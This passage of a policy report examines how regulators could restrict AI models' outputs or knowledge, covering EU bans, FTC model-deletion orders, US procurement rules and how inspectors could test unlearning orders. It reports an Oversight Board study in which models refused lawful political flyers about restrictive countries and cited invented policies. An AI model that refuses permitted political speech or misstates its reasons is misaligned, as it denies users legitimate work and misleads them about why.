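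The second condition matters most for open-weight models. If anyone can delete the filter from a downloaded copy, a regulator could reasonably say that deleting it is not a significant modification. The developer would then have to change the training data or the weights, though the regulation doesn't require either. A few hours of fine-tuning can undo most changes to a finished language model, and it is less clear whether that would count as a significant modification. The recitals say only that corrective measures should be reasonable for the system in question and take account of how the developer released it, including as open source.

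The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and that people can also complain or go to court. On the first day of the bans, the Commission used a different law to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps from spreading. It also published draft guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

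The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros could therefore be fined at most 140,000 euros. That is a weak deterrent for a small company whose whole business is undressing people in photographs, although such a company would also have to leave the market.

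### American orders to delete whole models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has gone further than European regulators in one respect, by making companies destroy models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. Everalbum had used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. It had to delete those people's photographs and every model it had developed with customers' photographs. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers accepted similar terms over data that an app had collected from children.

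The FTC reasoned that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully. This kind of order avoids the technical difficulties of unlearning, since nobody has to decide which weights hold a particular child's data. Compliance is also fairly easy to define, but it is harder to check because files are easy to copy. The Everalbum settlement relied on a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

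The models in these cases did narrow jobs, and their owners could replace them. If the FTC applied the same rule to a large language model, a company could have to delete a model trained on trillions of fragments of other text because of one unlawful collection of photographs or messages. A court might well find that excessive. The threat could still persuade a company to retrain the model or leave the data out of the next one. Deleting a model is a much better remedy for illegal data than for unwanted knowledge, because a new model trained on lawful documents could learn the same facts again.

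### Buying models and complaining about them

The American government can also influence models as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires outputs to be accurate about facts and history and to indicate uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not promote.

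The order doesn't require developers to remove any concept. A model that knew nothing about diversity policies would serve an agency poorly if it had to answer lawsuits about them. Companies can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results, and the order directs officials to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks the rules, the company has to pay to take it out of service.

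The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that asks agencies to collect documents, such as a company's acceptable-use policy and descriptions of the model, and to give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more detail, for instance about filters and later training. A company could satisfy much of this without showing that its model is neutral, and agencies have no agreed test of neutrality to run instead. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that sells one model to everyone may find it cheaper to adjust that model than to keep a separate version for the government.

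A complaint from a politician is sometimes enough to make a company restrict a model. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model, Gemma, had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that language models sometimes make things up, she told him to shut Gemma down. Google disabled consumer access the next day, according to Mchangama, who runs The Future of Free Speech, a research and advocacy group. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer factual questions from the public, and kept it available to developers.

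No one had to change the model's weights. The episode protected Blackburn from casual users of one website, but anyone who had downloaded Gemma could still generate the same stories. It also cut those users off from everything else the model could do, which makes it an even cruder remedy for a false story than ChatGPT's name filters.

In June 2026 the United States blocked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Cornelißen cites this as a warning to European developers that a model can quickly become unavailable. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. A company doesn't have to alter a model just because access to it is restricted, and it may not have done so even if access is later restored.

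### Why changed weights cross borders

A company that serves many countries usually runs copies of the same weights in several data centres. If it changes those weights to satisfy one government, users everywhere get the changed model. A filter runs separately for each request, so the company can switch it on only for users whose accounts or internet addresses are in that country. Some of those users will get round it by disguising where they are.

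A company can limit a weight change to the market that requires it by keeping two versions of its model. It can also store the change as a small set of additional weights that it loads only for some users, or train a model with removable modules, as in the GRAM experiments. Each version needs its own testing, and each later improvement has to work in all of them. If the market is small, the company may prefer to leave it or to use one version worldwide.

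The developer of an open-weight model no longer has this choice once the weights are public. DeepSeek R1's restrictions reached people in countries where no law required the restrictions, and most people who use an application built on R1 won't know about them.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether restrictions on speech might be spreading this way. The study was published by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. The researchers asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. They divided the countries into permissive and restrictive ones using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties. They sent the requests from Australia, through Google's and Microsoft's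 commercial services, to computers mostly in the United States.

On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about permissive countries and 34 percent of requests about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Some models refused to write flyers against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a supposed general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote them against Donald Trump or King Charles.

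The researchers also asked whether people should support or protest against each government. The models refused these questions about equally often for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. They usually advised against protesting because of the danger to protesters, not because they approved of the government.

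A filter limited to users in Thailand wouldn't have affected a request from Australia, so whatever caused the refusals applied more widely. It might have been in the weights, or in a filter that runs for everyone. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. Companies might have given in to governments, but ordinary safety training could also make a model more likely to refuse to help someone protest where protesters go to prison. Or the models might have learned the pattern from their training text, as models do from Chinese state media. The explanations that models give for refusing don't help identify the cause, because a model can make up a policy as easily as it can make up anything else.

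The study used a small number of prompts, and the Board doesn't present it as a finding about any particular model version. The 34 percent is an average over restrictive countries, and the models still complied with about two thirds of the requests. Even so, the study shows that a user in one country can face limits on speech that resemble another country's law. The Board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive about model output, and to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer.

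### Free speech and the case for regulating outputs

Mchangama objects that governments are using regulation, threats and public shaming to decide what people can learn from AI, well beyond clearly illegal material. Besides Blackburn's complaint, he cites a warning that the Dutch data-protection authority issued before a national election. The authority called chatbots unreliable and biased after finding that they recommended far-left and far-right parties too often. Chatbots are now built into search engines, email and word processors, so a company that gives in to such pressure could affect much of what people read and write.

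The Dutch example seems weaker than the American one. A warning that a chatbot gives poor voting advice adds information, and people can ignore it. A senator who tells a company to shut down a product has power over the laws that govern the company. But both examples show why the legal form matters. A statute at least has a text that courts can interpret. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* acknowledges that the bans on intimate imagery interfere with freedom of expression and claims that the interference is justified. Nobody had to make that argument in public before consumer access to Gemma ended.

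A government that decides to restrict a model has good reasons to restrict its outputs instead of its knowledge. A legislature can describe a forbidden picture in a few lines and make exceptions for doctors, journalists and people who consent. A court can then look at a picture and judge whether it breaks the rule. If the rule proves to be a mistake, a provider can remove a filter in an afternoon. A model that has really lost its knowledge of virology can't answer a vaccine researcher's questions until someone trains it on the subject again.

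But filters also make censorship cheap. A government would probably hide fewer events if it had to pay for a new model each time. Rules on outputs can also lead companies to block too much, because a forbidden image could cost them millions of euros, while refusing to make a lawful one costs them almost nothing. The EU's ban has no limit on unnecessary refusals. China's chatbot standard does, but the limit is there to make sure that chatbots give approved answers.

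On balance, a filter that applies in one country and tells users when it blocks something harms free speech less than a hidden change to weights that people use around the world. This is especially true of political speech. A filter offers hardly any protection against dangerous technical knowledge in an open-weight model, so the case for changing the training data or the weights is much stronger there.

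### What an inspector needs to see

Suppose an authority does order a change to the model. Marino and colleagues give a mathematical definition of what it would mean for the change to succeed. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so the same procedure can produce many slightly different models. Let A be the procedure of retraining without the forbidden documents, and U the procedure of training with them and then unlearning. The two are close enough if, for every possible property B of the resulting model:

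P(U has B) ≤ e^ε × P(A has B) + δ

P(A has B) ≤ e^ε × P(U has B) + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures give the same range of models, and the unlearning is exact. Larger values allow larger differences. Suppose B is "the model answers a forbidden question correctly", and 2 percent of retrained models would do so by luck. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, at most 1.105 × 0.02 + 0.001, or about 2.3 percent, of the unlearned models may answer correctly. Raising ε to 3 raises the limit to about 40 percent. A company could truthfully claim to meet the definition in both cases, so an order that used it would have to specify ε and δ.

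Nobody can measure this for a large model, because estimating the probabilities would require retraining the model many times. The definition also requires a list of documents to forget. Concepts come with no such list, and Marino and colleagues count this among the main unsolved problems.

An inspector therefore has to test for something more limited, and what the inspector needs depends on what the order requires.

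| The order requires that | The inspector needs | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The service doesn't give the material to users in one country | An ordinary account in that country | Whether the model would give it without the filters |
| The model itself doesn't give it | Access without the filters and the system prompt | Whether the knowledge is still in the weights |
| The knowledge is hard to recover | The weights, or supervised retraining by the company | Whether a better attack would succeed |
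| The developer didn't train on certain documents | The training data and records of the training run | Whether the model learned the same facts elsewhere |

Inspectors can check the first two rows just by asking the model questions, provided they ask enough to keep the sampling error small. For the third, they can use recovery tests on facts held out from the retraining, and probes if they also run them on shuffled labels. They should run the same tests on the original model, because a low score means little if the model never knew the subject.

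Under Article 92 the Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That clearly covers the second row. A recovery test requires retraining the model on expensive chips, and a company may argue that this goes beyond access. The Commission would have some leverage in that dispute because it could fine the company for refusing access.

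Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. If the file on the company's servers has the same hash, it contains the same weights. A version of the model with rounded weights has a different hash and needs its own test, since rounding can undo unlearning.

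Universities and rival companies can do all of this with an open-weight model without permission. If a company keeps its model private, the public has to trust the inspector, who has to trust the company about anything it doesn't show them.

### Writing an order that someone can check

An order to make a model forget how to enrich uranium would have to specify which technical knowledge it covers and at what level of detail. An order to "remove uranium" would be unusable, because uranium also comes up in discussions of geology, power stations, Marie Curie and the bombing of Hiroshima. The authority would probably define the knowledge in an annex of reference texts and questions written by specialists. Because the annex would be dangerous to publish, the authority could give the company part of it to work with and keep the rest for the inspector. This would also stop the company from training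 the model on the test questions.

The order must also specify what the model may still do. For example, a user might paste in a newspaper article about Iran's nuclear programme and ask for a summary. If the authority wants to allow this, it has to say so, or an inspector could record the summary as a failure. If the authority wants to forbid it, the company will also need to filter users' prompts, because even a model that never learned about enrichment can use information in the prompt.

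GLM-Z1 answered differently in Chinese and English, which shows that passing a test in one language is poor evidence that a model would pass in another. The authority could require tests in every language in which the company offers its service, including tests of common abbreviations and code words. That would be expensive for a model that works in a hundred languages, so the authority might accept thorough tests in the ten most used and spot checks in the others.

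No method can meet an order that the knowledge be "impossible to recover", because someone with enough documents can teach the subject to any capable model. The authority therefore has to set a limit on the attack the model must withstand. For example, it could require the model's score on the held-out questions to stay close to guessing after 10,000 steps of retraining, the limit used in *Deep Ignorance*. The order should also say how hard the inspector may try with adversarial prompts, and whether the model has to pass again after each update.

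Finally, the authority has to decide how much damage it will accept, and in which subjects. The order could set separate limits for nuclear medicine, reactor safety, general chemistry and arms control, because a limit on the drop in a broad test score such as MMLU alone would miss the kind of damage RMU did to virology. Orders about personal data need a further check. Marino and colleagues cite research showing that removing some people's records can make it easier to extract the records of others who never asked for removal.

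The authority also has to decide whether the company may keep the original weights. If the company keeps them, it can correct a mistake, but they could still be stolen. If it has to destroy them, as Everalbum had to destroy its models, the authority should first be sure that the altered model is sound.
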